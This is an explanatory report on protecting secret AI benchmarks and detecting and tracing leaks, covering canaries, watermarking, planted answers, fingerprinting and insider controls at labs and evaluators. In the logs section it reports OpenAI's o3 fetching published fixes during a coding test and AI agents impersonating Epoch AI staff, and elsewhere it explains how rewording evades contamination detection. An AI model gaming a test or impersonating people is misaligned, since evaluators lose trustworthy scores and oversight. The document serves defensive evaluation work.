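| Evaluator's own machines | Evaluator's computers | Published results | Answers and weights | Hardware | Labs won't share their weights |
| Secure enclave | Protected cloud machine | Agreed results | Agreed results, which may include answers | Legal work, code review, some speed | Flawed chips, or code that nobody has checked |
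| Encrypted computation | Lab's servers, or both sides' | Encrypted questions | Answers or score | Often hundreds of times slower | No proof of which model answered |

An evaluator testing a closed model today would do best to use an enclave if the lab will cooperate. Otherwise, it can combine a no-retention agreement with a first-contact rule, so that if the lab keeps the test data anyway, only later scores become unreliable.

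### Tests with no secret answers

Some tests don't need to be kept secret because their questions are newer than the model. MathArena, launched in 2025, gives models problems from mathematics competitions as soon as the competitions publish them. A model that finished training before the competition can't have memorised the problems, but later models may have trained on solutions posted online. A new question can also resemble old ones so closely that a model answers it by recalling them.

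Evaluators can also publish a program that writes new questions on demand. If a template for a word problem contains three numbers, each between 1 and 100, the program can produce a million versions and calculate the answer to each. Stealing any one version doesn't help a lab, but the lab can train its model on the program's output until the model has learned the template. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of changes before scoring, such as different names, different numbers or an added clause that doesn't matter, and reporting scores with and without them. A large drop suggests that the model relies more on the pattern than on the mathematics. New questions also don't stop an agent from looking for the answer during the test.

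Forecasting questions have no answers to leak when models are tested. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests models on events that haven't happened yet and scores them once the outcomes are known. But the evaluator may have to wait months for a score, and because luck affects scores, it takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but whose solutions a computer program can check. Checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. A program can instantly multiply two large numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, even if finding them took years. Epoch can publish the problems without weakening the test because there is no answer key.

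Romer objected that a rich lab could hire people to find the 50 withheld FrontierMath solutions. That objection is much weaker here, because a lab would have to solve one of these open problems, by hiring people or by computation, before it could train a model on the solution. Solving one would be a real achievement, though the model might not deserve the credit.

Each problem works as a clean test only until somebody publishes a solution. The collection can rank models only if they can solve some of the problems but not all. The method also suits few other subjects. No program can check whether a model gave good medical advice or whether a reply would help someone make a weapon, so safety tests still need graders and often a private set of prompts.

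### Checking a test that outsiders can't read

Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a secret test. OpenAI had access to the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and after examining them it estimated that about 30% are broken. If a hidden test has as many faults, a company could lose a contract because the answer key marked its model's correct answer wrong, and the company would have no way to appeal.

Rajore and colleagues propose an audit by random sampling. An auditor picks 100 questions at random, and the test's owner reveals them with their answers. If at least 5% of the whole test were faulty, the chance that all 100 were sound would be at most

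0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

An auditor who checks 100 questions and finds no faults can be confident that the error rate is below 5%, but one more person has then seen those questions.

This is too strict as a pass-or-fail rule for real tests. A fault rate of 2% would be good for difficult material, but a sample of 100 questions would then have only about a 13% chance of containing no faults. An auditor should count the faults instead. Two faults in 100 would suggest a fault rate of about 2%, with the true rate probably between 0.2% and 7%.

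A dishonest owner could show the auditor good questions and use worse ones in the test. Cryptographic commitments, which work like locked boxes, prevent this. The owner hands over every question in its own box before the auditor chooses which to open. The owner can't change the contents afterward and supplies keys only for the chosen boxes. An enclave can then check that the test questions match the ones in the boxes. Without an enclave, the owner needs a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that the questions match without revealing them.

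Auditors can judge individual questions by sampling them, but a sample won't show whether the test measures the right thing. Two hundred sound questions about school chemistry would pass every check without showing much about whether a model could help build a weapon. Rajore and colleagues suggest running some audits as programs inside the enclave, so that the auditor sees only the result. This would work for counting duplicates or checking the balance of topics, but not for checks that need an expert's judgement.

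ARC Prize keeps a test set hidden but publishes its testing software, its rules and replays of models' runs on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone can look for design faults in the public tasks. A panel of three academics reviews the method, but not each result. ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from the hidden test set, so outsiders still have to trust that the hidden tasks are as well made as the public ones.

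An evaluator can answer the objection more fully by publishing each set of questions after retiring it. Outsiders can then find errors and rescore the models, and expecting this scrutiny gives the evaluator a reason to write the questions carefully. The corrections may come a year after customers have chosen a model, but otherwise customers would never learn that a score was wrong.

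## Detecting a leak and tracing its source

The owner of a secret test usually learns of a leak when a model scores surprisingly well or a file turns up where it shouldn't be. The owner then has to find out whether the model trained on the test and, if so, whose copy the questions came from. Statistical tests can often show whether the model trained on the questions, but tracing the copy depends mostly on precautions the owner took before handing any out.

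### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique random text that a dataset's owner places in the data. Developers usually use canaries to keep tests out of their training data, by searching for known strings and dropping any document that contains one. If a developer didn't run that filter, or it failed, the model may repeat the string, which is evidence that it was trained on the data.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how to check for a leak. The benchmark tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently according to the race and gender that a name suggests. Its test data contains a canary, a 28-character marker string. A program searches everything a submitted model wrote for the exact string, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then looks for near misses, because a model may reproduce the string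 with a wrong letter or a missing end. The program slides a 28-character window along the text and counts the fewest single-character edits that would turn the window into the canary. The similarity is 1 minus the number of edits divided by 28, and the program flags anything that reaches 0.85, so it catches copies with up to four edits.

To measure false alarms, the team ran the program on 528 texts that models had written without seeing the canary. It flagged none. A sample of that size can only show that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.6% per text, but the closest match scored 0.308, far below the threshold.

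The same string appears in the benchmark's public code repository and on every item of its unpublished set. A model trained on the repository could have picked up the string there, which is ordinary contamination. If a developer never had access to the repository, a match suggests that the private set leaked. But large labs train on huge amounts of public code, and few could show that they had skipped one repository, so for them a match would be ambiguous. The owner could avoid this ambiguity by using different strings for the public and private files.

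A match can also have an innocent cause, such as a user pasting the repository into a prompt, and a thief can delete a canary with one search-and-replace. Morla and colleagues therefore call their canary "a tripwire, not a contamination test".

An owner who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to text can test for a leak without waiting for the model to reproduce the canary. In a method that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out in 2019, the owner generates, say, 999 unpublished random strings of the same form and compares their probabilities with the canary's. If the canary has the highest probability of the 1,000, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 1,000.

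### Tests that use a model's probabilities

A language model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on. It is hard to know what probability the model would have given the same text without that training, but researchers have found several ways to estimate it.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions to test whether a model has seen them. If the questions are in random order, a model that has memorised the file will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, while a model that has never seen the file will not systematically favour either. The team split each benchmark into 50 blocks, compared the published order within each block with about 50 shuffled versions, and combined the differences into one p-value, which is the chance of a result at least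 that extreme if the model had never seen the data. A small p-value is therefore evidence of exposure.

The method was checked on a small model (1.4 billion parameters) trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. It detected every set that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but none of the three that appeared once (p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48). The threshold for detection was around four copies.

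They then tried it on public models of the time and found little. The strongest result was for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. They treated this with caution because they had run 38 tests, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in about 4% of such batches. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to other benchmarks and flagged several multilingual datasets in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

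Some flags of this kind are false, because a file that groups similar questions together is easier for any model to predict in its original order. When Oren's team checked control models that could not have seen MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the test flagged 14 of its 57 subject files.

The item-order test is no longer of much practical use to the owner of a held-out set. It detects a model trained several times on the whole file, word for word and in order, but someone who deliberately trains on a stolen test would probably shuffle the items.

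#### Watermarked questions

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, put a statistical mark in the wording of benchmark questions. Before releasing a benchmark, the owner has a language model rephrase every question. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the two preceding tokens to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the model towards green tokens. One question became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens were green, compared with 47% in an unmarked rephrasing.

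To test a suspect model, the owner feeds it the marked questions and records which token the model rates most likely at each point. A model that never saw the questions should pick green about half the time. A model that trained on them absorbs some of their bias toward green. In one run, the contaminated model picked green for 53% of 47,000 tokens. Chance would give 23,500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 108. The model picked about 1,410 more, which is 13 standard deviations above chance.

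The team trained billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens and inserted the marked benchmarks into a few of the 10,000 training batches. The table shows how much each score rose as a result, with the p-value of the detection test.

| Contaminated batches | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU sample (325,000 tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no rise, p = 0.5 | no rise, p = 0.5 | no rise, p = 0.13 |
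| 4 | 4.3 points, p = 0.001 | 3.1 points, p = 0.06 | 5.1 points, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 9.5 points, p = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 points, p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | 18.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² | 24.9 points, p < 10⁻¹² | 23.5 points, p < 10⁻¹² |

Cheating is easier to detect when it raises scores more and when the test is longer. MMLU questions average 65 tokens, so a private test of 500 similar questions would have about 32,500 tokens, half as many as ARC-Challenge. Even on ARC-Challenge, a three-point gain went undetected at the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

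#### Comparing a released version with versions kept back

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a way to detect a test that appeared in the training data only once. The owner again rephrases the questions with a watermarking model, but makes several versions of each, using a different key for every version. The owner releases one version and keeps the others private. All the versions mean the same thing and come from the same process, so the released one should be about as surprising as the rest to a model that has seen none of them. For each question, the owner subtracts the private versions' average surprise from the released version's, then tests whether the differences are below zero on average.

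Earlier methods compared the original human-written questions with machine rephrasings. That comparison is unfair because models tend to favor machine-written text whether or not they were trained on it.

Rastogi's team tested their method by continuing to train an existing billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four benchmarks. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The method detected all four, with p-values from 7 × 10⁻⁴ down to 7 × 10⁻⁶. An earlier method, which compares originals with rephrasings, detected one. The team also checked for false alarms, six times on a model that had seen none of the material and six times on fresh questions marked with the same keys as the contaminated ones. None of the twelve p-values fell below 0.05. This is reassuring but not very informative, since a test that wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases would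 pass all twelve checks more than half the time.

The method needs about 600 questions to give p-values near 0.001 reliably. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, multiplied by the square root of the number of questions. With 600 questions, a difference of one eighth of a standard deviation gives a test statistic of 0.125 × √600 ≈ 3.1 and a p-value of about 0.001. With 150 questions, the same difference gives a test statistic of about 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.06.

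#### Where these tests fail

Both watermark methods need the model's predictions for text the evaluator supplies, but companies often give customers only the model's answers. A lab under suspicion could test its own model, but it would have a conflict of interest. If the lab agreed, an enclave like the one in the Gemini pilots would let an evaluator run the test without seeing the weights.

The experiments also used small models and far less text than the leading labs train on. Rastogi and colleagues found that their signal weakened as the training data grew, though more slowly beyond 4 billion tokens. They expect larger models to memorise more, which would make leaks easier to detect. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

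Deliberate evasion is a worse problem. Sander and colleagues designed their method mainly for accidental leaks and acknowledge that a cheat could rephrase the questions to weaken the mark. In Singh's experiment with leaked programming tasks, described earlier, rewording the tasks barely reduced the benefit of training on them. A thief can therefore remove most of the evidence by having an AI model reword the whole test, while still getting most of the benefit.

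### Comparing exposed and held-out questions

Evaluators can also look for exposure using only scores. If a developer has had access to some of the questions but not others, its model should do about equally well on both, unless the access helped.

Suppose that a model solves 60% of 250 exposed questions (150) and 44% of 50 held-out ones (22). The 300 FrontierMath problems that OpenAI commissioned split in the same proportions, although these scores are invented. Overall the model solves 172 of 300, or 57.3%. If it were equally good at both sets, the typical difference between the two scores from luck alone would be

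√(0.573 × 0.427 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 7.7 percentage points.

The actual difference is 16 points, which is 16 / 7.7 ≈ 2.1 times the typical difference (this ratio is called z). Luck would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. Most statisticians would call this suggestive. A model that solved 44% of the 50 questions could have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 58%, so that score is very uncertain by itself.

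The gap must be at least 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Adding more exposed questions would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the 50 unexposed questions.

| Held-out questions | Smallest significant gap, 250 exposed questions | Smallest significant gap, 1,000 exposed questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 15.0 points | 14.0 points |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 10.2 points |
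| 250 | 8.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 500 | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |

The largest exposure effect Singh measured was 10.7 points. An evaluator comparing 250 exposed questions with 50 held-out ones would detect an effect of that size less than a third of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. If the held-out questions were five points harder, the unexplained gap would shrink to 11 points and z to about 1.4, which is weak evidence of a leak. The best protection is to choose the held-out questions at random when the test is created. An owner who didn't do that can still give both sets to a model that finished training before the test existed. If that model scores seven points lower on the held-out questions, seven points of the suspect's 16-point gap probably come from difficulty.

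A significant gap can have other causes. Angulo and colleagues call a larger-than-chance gap between original and altered questions "evidence, not proof", and the same caution applies here.

### Marked copies and planted answers

Proof that a model was trained on a test doesn't identify the person or firm that supplied the test. An evaluator may have given the questions to a sponsor, two contractors and a panel of reviewers. To trace a leak to one of them, the evaluator has to give each recipient a marked copy, a version of the document or dataset altered slightly so that it can be matched to that recipient if it leaks.

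Suppose the owner writes two equally good wordings of each of 500 questions and randomly picks one wording of each question for every recipient. If 20 of the questions then appear on a website, the source's copy will match all 20. An innocent recipient's copy matches each question with probability one half, so its chance of matching all 20 is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰). If only ten questions appear and there are 20 recipients, the chance that some innocent recipient's copy matches all ten is about 2%. The owner should therefore vary the wording throughout the document, because the leaker may publish only a page of it.

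Besides changing the wording, the owner can mark a copy by varying the names in a word problem or the order of the questions, which a recipient might not notice. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem makes a sturdier mark, because the answer changes too and the mark survives rewording. It also takes more work, because the owner has to check every version.

Marks can in principle be detected in a model as well as in a document. If each recipient of a test had its own watermarked version, the owner could check which version a suspect model assigns the highest probability, much as Rastogi's team compared the released version with the private ones. The team didn't test this way of tracing a leak.

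Rewording a test to mark each copy can change models' scores. When Rastogi's team rephrased test questions, the ranking of the five models they tried stayed the same, but individual scores moved by up to 3.1 points in either direction. An evaluator that gave each lab's model different wording would add that much noise to the comparison between labs. It would do better to run one master version on every model and mark only the copies that go to people.

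#### Planted wrong answers

An owner can also mark the answer key by replacing the correct answers to a few questions with wrong ones that differ in each recipient's copy. If the correct answer is 48,320 and one contractor's key has 48,117, a model that answers 48,117 has almost certainly trained on that contractor's key.

Evaluators could use planted answers to check any commercial model for leaked test data, since they need only its ordinary replies. The method can still work if a thief paraphrases every question, because the thief will usually leave the answers unchanged.

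Planting wrong answers to detect a leak works badly on multiple-choice tests, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question could pick the planted option by luck up to a third of the time if it guesses at random, or more often if the option is tempting. With five planted answers, a model that guessed uniformly among the wrong options would match all five about 0.4% of the time, or (1/3)⁵. The owner should plant answers that nobody would otherwise choose.

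The same idea works in coding tests, where the hidden checks can include an arbitrary rule such as an odd file name. Following a rule that has no reason behind it would be much stronger evidence of a leak than following the textbook vocal ranges in the Terminal-Bench chorale.

The owner has to keep a list of the planted wrong answers and exclude those questions from the real scores, or it will grade correct answers as wrong. A careful recipient may also pay experts to check the key before using it. They would find and correct the errors, which would remove the marks used to trace the leak.

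### How likely is it that one recipient leaked?

Often the recipients hold overlapping sets of material that nobody has marked. In 2011 the computer scientists Panagiotis Papadimitriou and Hector Garcia-Molina published a way to estimate how strongly a leak points to each of them. For a given recipient, the probability that it leaked something is

1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p) / |Vₜ|),

where the product runs over every leaked item t that the recipient held. The letter p stands for the chance that the item got out some other way, for instance because someone guessed it or found it elsewhere, and |Vₜ| is the number of recipients who held item t.

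The probability that one of the recipients leaked a given item is 1 − p. The formula divides this equally among the recipients who held the item, so the chance that this recipient leaked it is (1 − p) / |Vₜ|. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that the recipient didn't leak the item. Multiplying these results over all the items gives the chance that the recipient leaked none of them, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that the recipient leaked at least one.

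Suppose that ten items leak and p is 0.5. Recipient A held all ten, and recipient B held five of them. Each of the five items that both held contributes a factor of 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, and each of the five that only A held contributes a factor of 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5.

- For A, the probability is 1 − 0.75⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 99%.
- For B, it is 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%.

The figures add up to more than 100% because both A and B could have leaked something. But 76% is high for B, given that A alone could account for the whole leak and B could not. The figure is that high because the formula treats every item as a separate leak. Someone who steals a test usually copies a file, so all the items leak together.

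The answer is very different if we assume that exactly one of the two leaked everything it held, and that they were equally suspect beforehand. If A did it, all ten items would appear. If B did it, the five items that B never had must each have got out some other way, and the probability of all five doing so is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. The odds are then 32 to 1 that A was the source, and the probability that it was B falls to about 3%.

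The value of p matters as much as the assumption about copying, and it is usually a guess.

| Chance of getting an item elsewhere (p) | A, by the formula | B, by the formula | B, if one of them leaked a whole file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 76% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 23% | 37% |

The middle two columns are poor grounds for accusing anybody. The formula is more useful for deciding who receives which items, because it shows how quickly overlapping copies weaken the evidence. An evaluator that gives each reviewer a separate block of questions makes |Vₜ| equal to 1 for every item. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina also suggest adding fake items. Nobody could obtain a fake item elsewhere, so p is 0, and if only one recipient held it, its factor in the formula becomes 1 − 1/1 = 0. A single such item in the leaked file therefore raises the probability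 for that recipient to 100%.

### When recipients compare copies

Simple marks fail if two recipients work together. Suppose two sentences in the document each come in version 0 or version 1, and four recipients get copies marked 00, 01, 10 and 11. The recipients with 01 and 10 compare their copies and see that both sentences differ. They can then publish a copy marked 00 or 11, and an innocent recipient gets the blame.

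In 1995, Dan Boneh and James Shaw assumed that recipients who collude by comparing their copies can alter the document only where those copies differ, since they can't recognise a mark they all share. Under that assumption, they proved that no set of marks is foolproof when there are three or more recipients and two of them may collude, so the owner has to accept some small chance of accusing the wrong person. They also designed marks, known as fingerprinting codes, that keep this chance below any level the owner chooses. The number of marks grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so preparing for twice as many colluders takes about 16 times as many marks.

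In 2003 Gábor Tardos found a code whose length grows only with the square of the number of colluders. At each place where the document has two versions, the owner secretly picks what share of the copies will get version 1, often a very small or very large share. If a rare version turns up in the leaked copy, the few recipients who had it get many points. The owner adds up each recipient's points over all the places. An innocent recipient's total stays near zero, while at least one colluder's rises above a threshold.

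Tardos proved that a fingerprinting code of length 100 × c² × ln(n/ε) is sufficient, where c is the number of colluders, n the number of recipients, and ε the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. For 20 recipients and a 1% chance of error, this comes to about 760 × c².

| Colluders to withstand | Marks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (no collusion) | 5, with simple marks |
| 2 | about 3,000 |
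| 3 | about 6,800 |
| 5 | about 19,000 |

Later researchers have shortened the code several-fold, but it remains long. By Tardos's figure, a 500-question test with one mark per question is too short to withstand even two colluders. Film studios can use such codes because a film has millions of pixels to alter, but a short safety report or a one-line finding about a model's weakness has almost no room for them.

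One person with an AI model can now reword a whole document in a minute, including the places where colluders' copies match, which Boneh and Shaw assumed would stay unchanged. Altered numbers, planted answers and fake items survive rewording, but two colluding recipients can find them by comparing their answer keys. For a test with a few dozen recipients, limiting how many hold the full key is probably easier than building a fingerprinting code that withstands collusion.

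### Logs, decoys and devices

When the leaked file carries no mark, investigators have to work from access logs, which list the accounts that opened or copied the file and when. These logs are most useful when the file changes often. If the leaked copy includes a correction the owner made on 4 March but lacks one made on 18 March, someone probably took it between those dates, and the log may list only a dozen accounts that opened it then.

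Logs record which account was used, but the person using it may not be its owner. The attacker who stole METR's key in March used a valid credential. In the October incident on its website, Epoch AI found that the AI agents had impersonated its staff. Such tactics can make a log point to an innocent employee. Logs also cover only the systems their owner runs. If an employee photographs a screen or remembers an attack that works, the log shows only that they opened the file, which is part of their job.

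Investigators need records to rule things out, so METR's extra logging of database queries should make it easier to establish what an attacker did or did not read in a future incident.

A decoy is a fake file, account or web address that no legitimate user has a reason to open. A thief's activity is hard to spot among thousands of normal log entries, but even a single visit to a decoy deserves attention. The decoy on Epoch's website received more than three requests a second, so the visitor was clearly software. The request rate didn't show whose software it was, and Epoch might still not know if Trajectory Labs hadn't come forward.

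Owners can also plant decoys in documents, such as a fake password in a folder of red-team results. If somebody tries the password, the login attempt reveals the time and the network address. If an evaluator puts a different fake password in each recipient's copy, the attempt also identifies the leaked copy. The method would catch a thief who tries the password, but not one who only reads the documents.

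When a model under test is suspected of taking the answers, evaluators can use its transcripts as they would use logs. NIST found cases in which OpenAI's o3, asked to repair open-source code, looked for the published fix, either by reading the latest version of the code on GitHub or by installing the newest release and reading its source. In one transcript, o3 explained that it would download the fix for "a lesson". Reviewers could see this because the transcripts recorded all the commands. Transcripts are less trustworthy after a break-in. Angulo and colleagues note that investigators of the July incident at Hugging Face found that the transcripts had been altered, so evaluators need a separate record of network traffic, stored where the model can't reach it.

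#### Examining a device

If investigators suspect someone, they may examine that person's computer or phone. The examiner first makes a forensic image, an exact copy of everything on the drive, and computes its hash so that anyone can check later that the copy hasn't changed. The original can then go back into use. In the Apple case, OpenAI agreed to collect forensic images from 14 employees' devices.

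On a typical computer, the examiner may find which USB drives someone plugged in, which files they opened recently, and what they sent to personal cloud storage. Deleted files sometimes survive, though modern solid-state drives tend to erase them quickly. A file with the same hash as the owner's test set is identical to it, but a thief may have edited their copy, which changes the hash, so a careful examiner also searches for distinctive phrases from the questions.

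The main obstacle to tracing a leak is getting access to the devices involved. An evaluator can copy the contents of laptops it issued, but not a former contractor's phone or a competitor's servers, unless the owner agrees or a court orders it. Private messaging apps can delete messages automatically. Most firms don't search devices when somebody resigns, so transfers like those OpenAI alleges against its returning Apple employee can go unnoticed for months.

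### How far to trust a result

How much a detection should change an evaluator's mind depends on the test's error rates and on how likely exposure was to begin with. Suppose that an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model trained on its secret questions. It uses a test that catches 30% of such cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean models. If the test raises a flag, the chance of exposure becomes

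(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 99%.

If the test wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, the same flag would raise the chance of a leak to only 60%. A p-value just under 0.05 is therefore weak grounds for an accusation, and weaker still if the evaluator has checked 20 models, because the test would wrongly flag about one of them even if all were clean.

Even a 99% chance that a model was exposed to the test questions doesn't establish how they reached it. An employee may have copied the file, or a contractor may have pasted it into a chatbot. The lab's own servers received the questions whenever an evaluator tested an earlier model, and a careless setting could have put them into training data. A planted answer can identify which recipient's copy leaked, but someone may have stolen that copy. If METR had held a marked test in May and the attackers had taken it, the marks would have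 pointed to METR.

A match does not show that a lab trained on the test deliberately. Five hundred questions could end up in a training set of trillions of tokens because an engineer wanted a better score or because nobody ran a filter. The evidence that would distinguish these explanations, such as staff messages or a record of someone switching the filter off, is inside the lab.

If the test in the example raises no flag, the chance that the model trained on the questions falls only from 20% to about 15%, because the test misses 70% of real cases. A canary misses any copy from which someone removed the string, and the watermark tests miss most copies that have been thoroughly reworded. Angulo and colleagues argue that outside probing of a closed model can't establish that a test stayed out of its training data. Their proposed disclosure form for benchmark scores allows "unknown" as an entry,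 which is the truthful answer for many closed models.

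## Controls on insiders at labs and evaluators

Tracing a leak doesn't help much once a rival has read a safety finding, so labs and evaluators try to prevent leaks, mainly by limiting what each person can see and copy. The insider may be an honest researcher who says too much over dinner or an engineer who has just accepted a job at a competitor, and a control that stops one may not stop the other.

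### METR's rules

The fullest public account comes from METR, which described its confidentiality rules in February 2026. These rules mainly address slips in conversation and in METR's computer systems, although METR says that limiting who knows what also reduces the threat from insiders.

METR assigns information to one of six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which is closed to most colleagues. The levels cover unreleased models and METR's relationships with labs, policy work and funding. Slack channels and documents have the level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember how sensitive something is. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing, which should prevent leaks through misaddressed emails. METR also controls channel membership centrally, so staff can't mistakenly add someone who shouldn't have access.

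METR extends its animal codenames to the developers of unreleased models. Staff write "playful-panda lab" instead of the company's name, so a message sent to the wrong person doesn't reveal whose model it is about. Only the researchers assigned to an evaluation can run the model and read its output. Other employees who move to a competitor therefore can't describe what the model can do, and a thief who takes over their accounts won't find the transcripts.

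METR also makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation, because its agents are public and its core staff can read the code that analyses results. If researchers made their adjustments in the shared version, a changed setting could reveal, for example, that the model accepts much longer documents than any model on sale.

New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in a live mock interview, because refusing to answer can reveal as much as answering. Suppose a reporter asks an employee whether METR has an unreleased model from each of four labs, and the employee truthfully replies "no", "no", "no comment" and "no". The reporter can now infer that METR probably has the third lab's model. Staff can avoid this only by giving the same answer to every such question, even when the true answer is a harmless no. That feels unnatural in conversation, so METR provides standard responses.

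METR allows its staff to say that it found one lab's model better than another's at autonomous tasks. Except in official communication, it asks them not to say that no lab has a model close to being able to do a particular task. Most people would only be giving an opinion, but because METR's staff test unreleased models, their statement may reveal something about all of those models. METR's list of easy ways to leak information by accident includes calendar titles, prediction-market bets and rooms with poor soundproofing.

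METR staff can flag possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel. The organization keeps a log of slips and near-misses, reviews what went wrong, and publicly thanks people who handle secrets carefully. The log should help prevent repeat mistakes, but only if staff can report their own without expecting to lose their jobs.

METR's technical controls do more against deliberate theft, although a determined insider can get around each of them.

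| Control at METR | What it makes harder | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logins that need a security key and, for most services, an approved device | Using a stolen password | An insider using their own login |
| A list of approved programs for work computers | Installing software that copies files out | Photographing the screen |
| Encryption that only approved devices can undo, for some sensitive files | Reading a copy sent to a personal account | Reading the file at work and remembering it |
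| Central logs with automatic alerts, escalated after 12 hours | Odd behaviour going unnoticed | Access that looks like normal work |
| Regular reviews of who can open what | Accounts that stay open after someone leaves | Misuse between two reviews |

These controls also protect only the machines that METR manages, and the key stolen in March was on a researcher's personal server.

### Compartments and approvals at the labs

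OpenAI restricts access by project. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times, employees could open only the projects they were cleared for, a practice known as "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who were also cleared. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the restrictions covered code and data as well as conversations.

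Compartments limit what a departing employee can take to a competitor. They can't prevent a competitor from training on a model's output, because anyone with an ordinary customer account can collect the model's answers. OpenAI tightened its security after accusations that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had trained its models on output from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also keeps its internal systems offline unless someone has approved a connection. This "deny-by-default" rule stops employees and AI agents on those systems from uploading a folder to personal cloud storage without approval. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet and requires fingerprint scans to enter some offices. An offline computer would protect an answer key well, and storing the key there would be practical because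 few people need it and the grading software can run on the same machine.

Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard called ASL-3. One of them, two-party authorisation, requires a second person to approve access to the model's weights, so an insider trying to steal them would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. Other controls let only approved software run on staff computers and require checks on changes to important systems.

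Two-party authorisation would suit an answer key that staff open four times a year, because the second person has time to question each request. It would work badly for red-team results if, for example, 30 people needed the records on each of 230 working days. Colleagues would then have to approve 6,900 requests a year and would soon be approving them without checking.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and can block traffic that looks suspicious. The control relies on the size of the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabits a second, copying them out takes

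8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds,

or about nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. A held-out test of 6 megabytes would get through the same connection in five seconds. Labs have designed some of their most impressive controls for weights, and those controls do little for test questions or safety findings.

#### Security levels

Much of the vocabulary for comparing these defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand. SL1 covers amateurs, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

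Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar name but a different scope. In the policy behind it, Anthropic promised controls on "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. When Anthropic activated the standard, it said it still had work to do on sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now considers some of its earlier commitments sensible only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the new policy requires Anthropic's own security to cover insider threats. The policy also recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive,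 and names RAND's SL4. Including the chief executive matters because two-party authorisation fails if the second person reports to the first.

A recommendation to the industry is weaker than a promise because companies can ignore it without breaking their word. RAND's levels also concern the theft of weights, so a lab could reach SL4 for its weights and still give every engineer access to its red-team results.

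### When people leave and join

A lab in California can't rely on non-compete clauses to keep staff from joining a rival, so it has to protect its secrets when employees leave. The simplest step is to close all of an employee's accounts on their last day and collect every device. Apple's dispute with OpenAI shows how easily a large company can fail to do this.

A security team can also check what a person downloaded before resigning. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which collects cases of insider crime, reported in 2011 that many of the insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. The check has to cover old logs, because people usually decide to leave before they tell their employer.

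Most of the people this check flags will be innocent. Suppose that 400 people leave a lab in a year and 14 of them take files, the same proportion as Apple suspects among its former staff at OpenAI. If the check catches 80% of the thieves and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it flags about 11 thieves and 39 innocent people, so only 22% of those flagged have done anything wrong. An engineer may download a lot in the last month to write good handover notes, so the lab should first ask the person flagged for an explanation.

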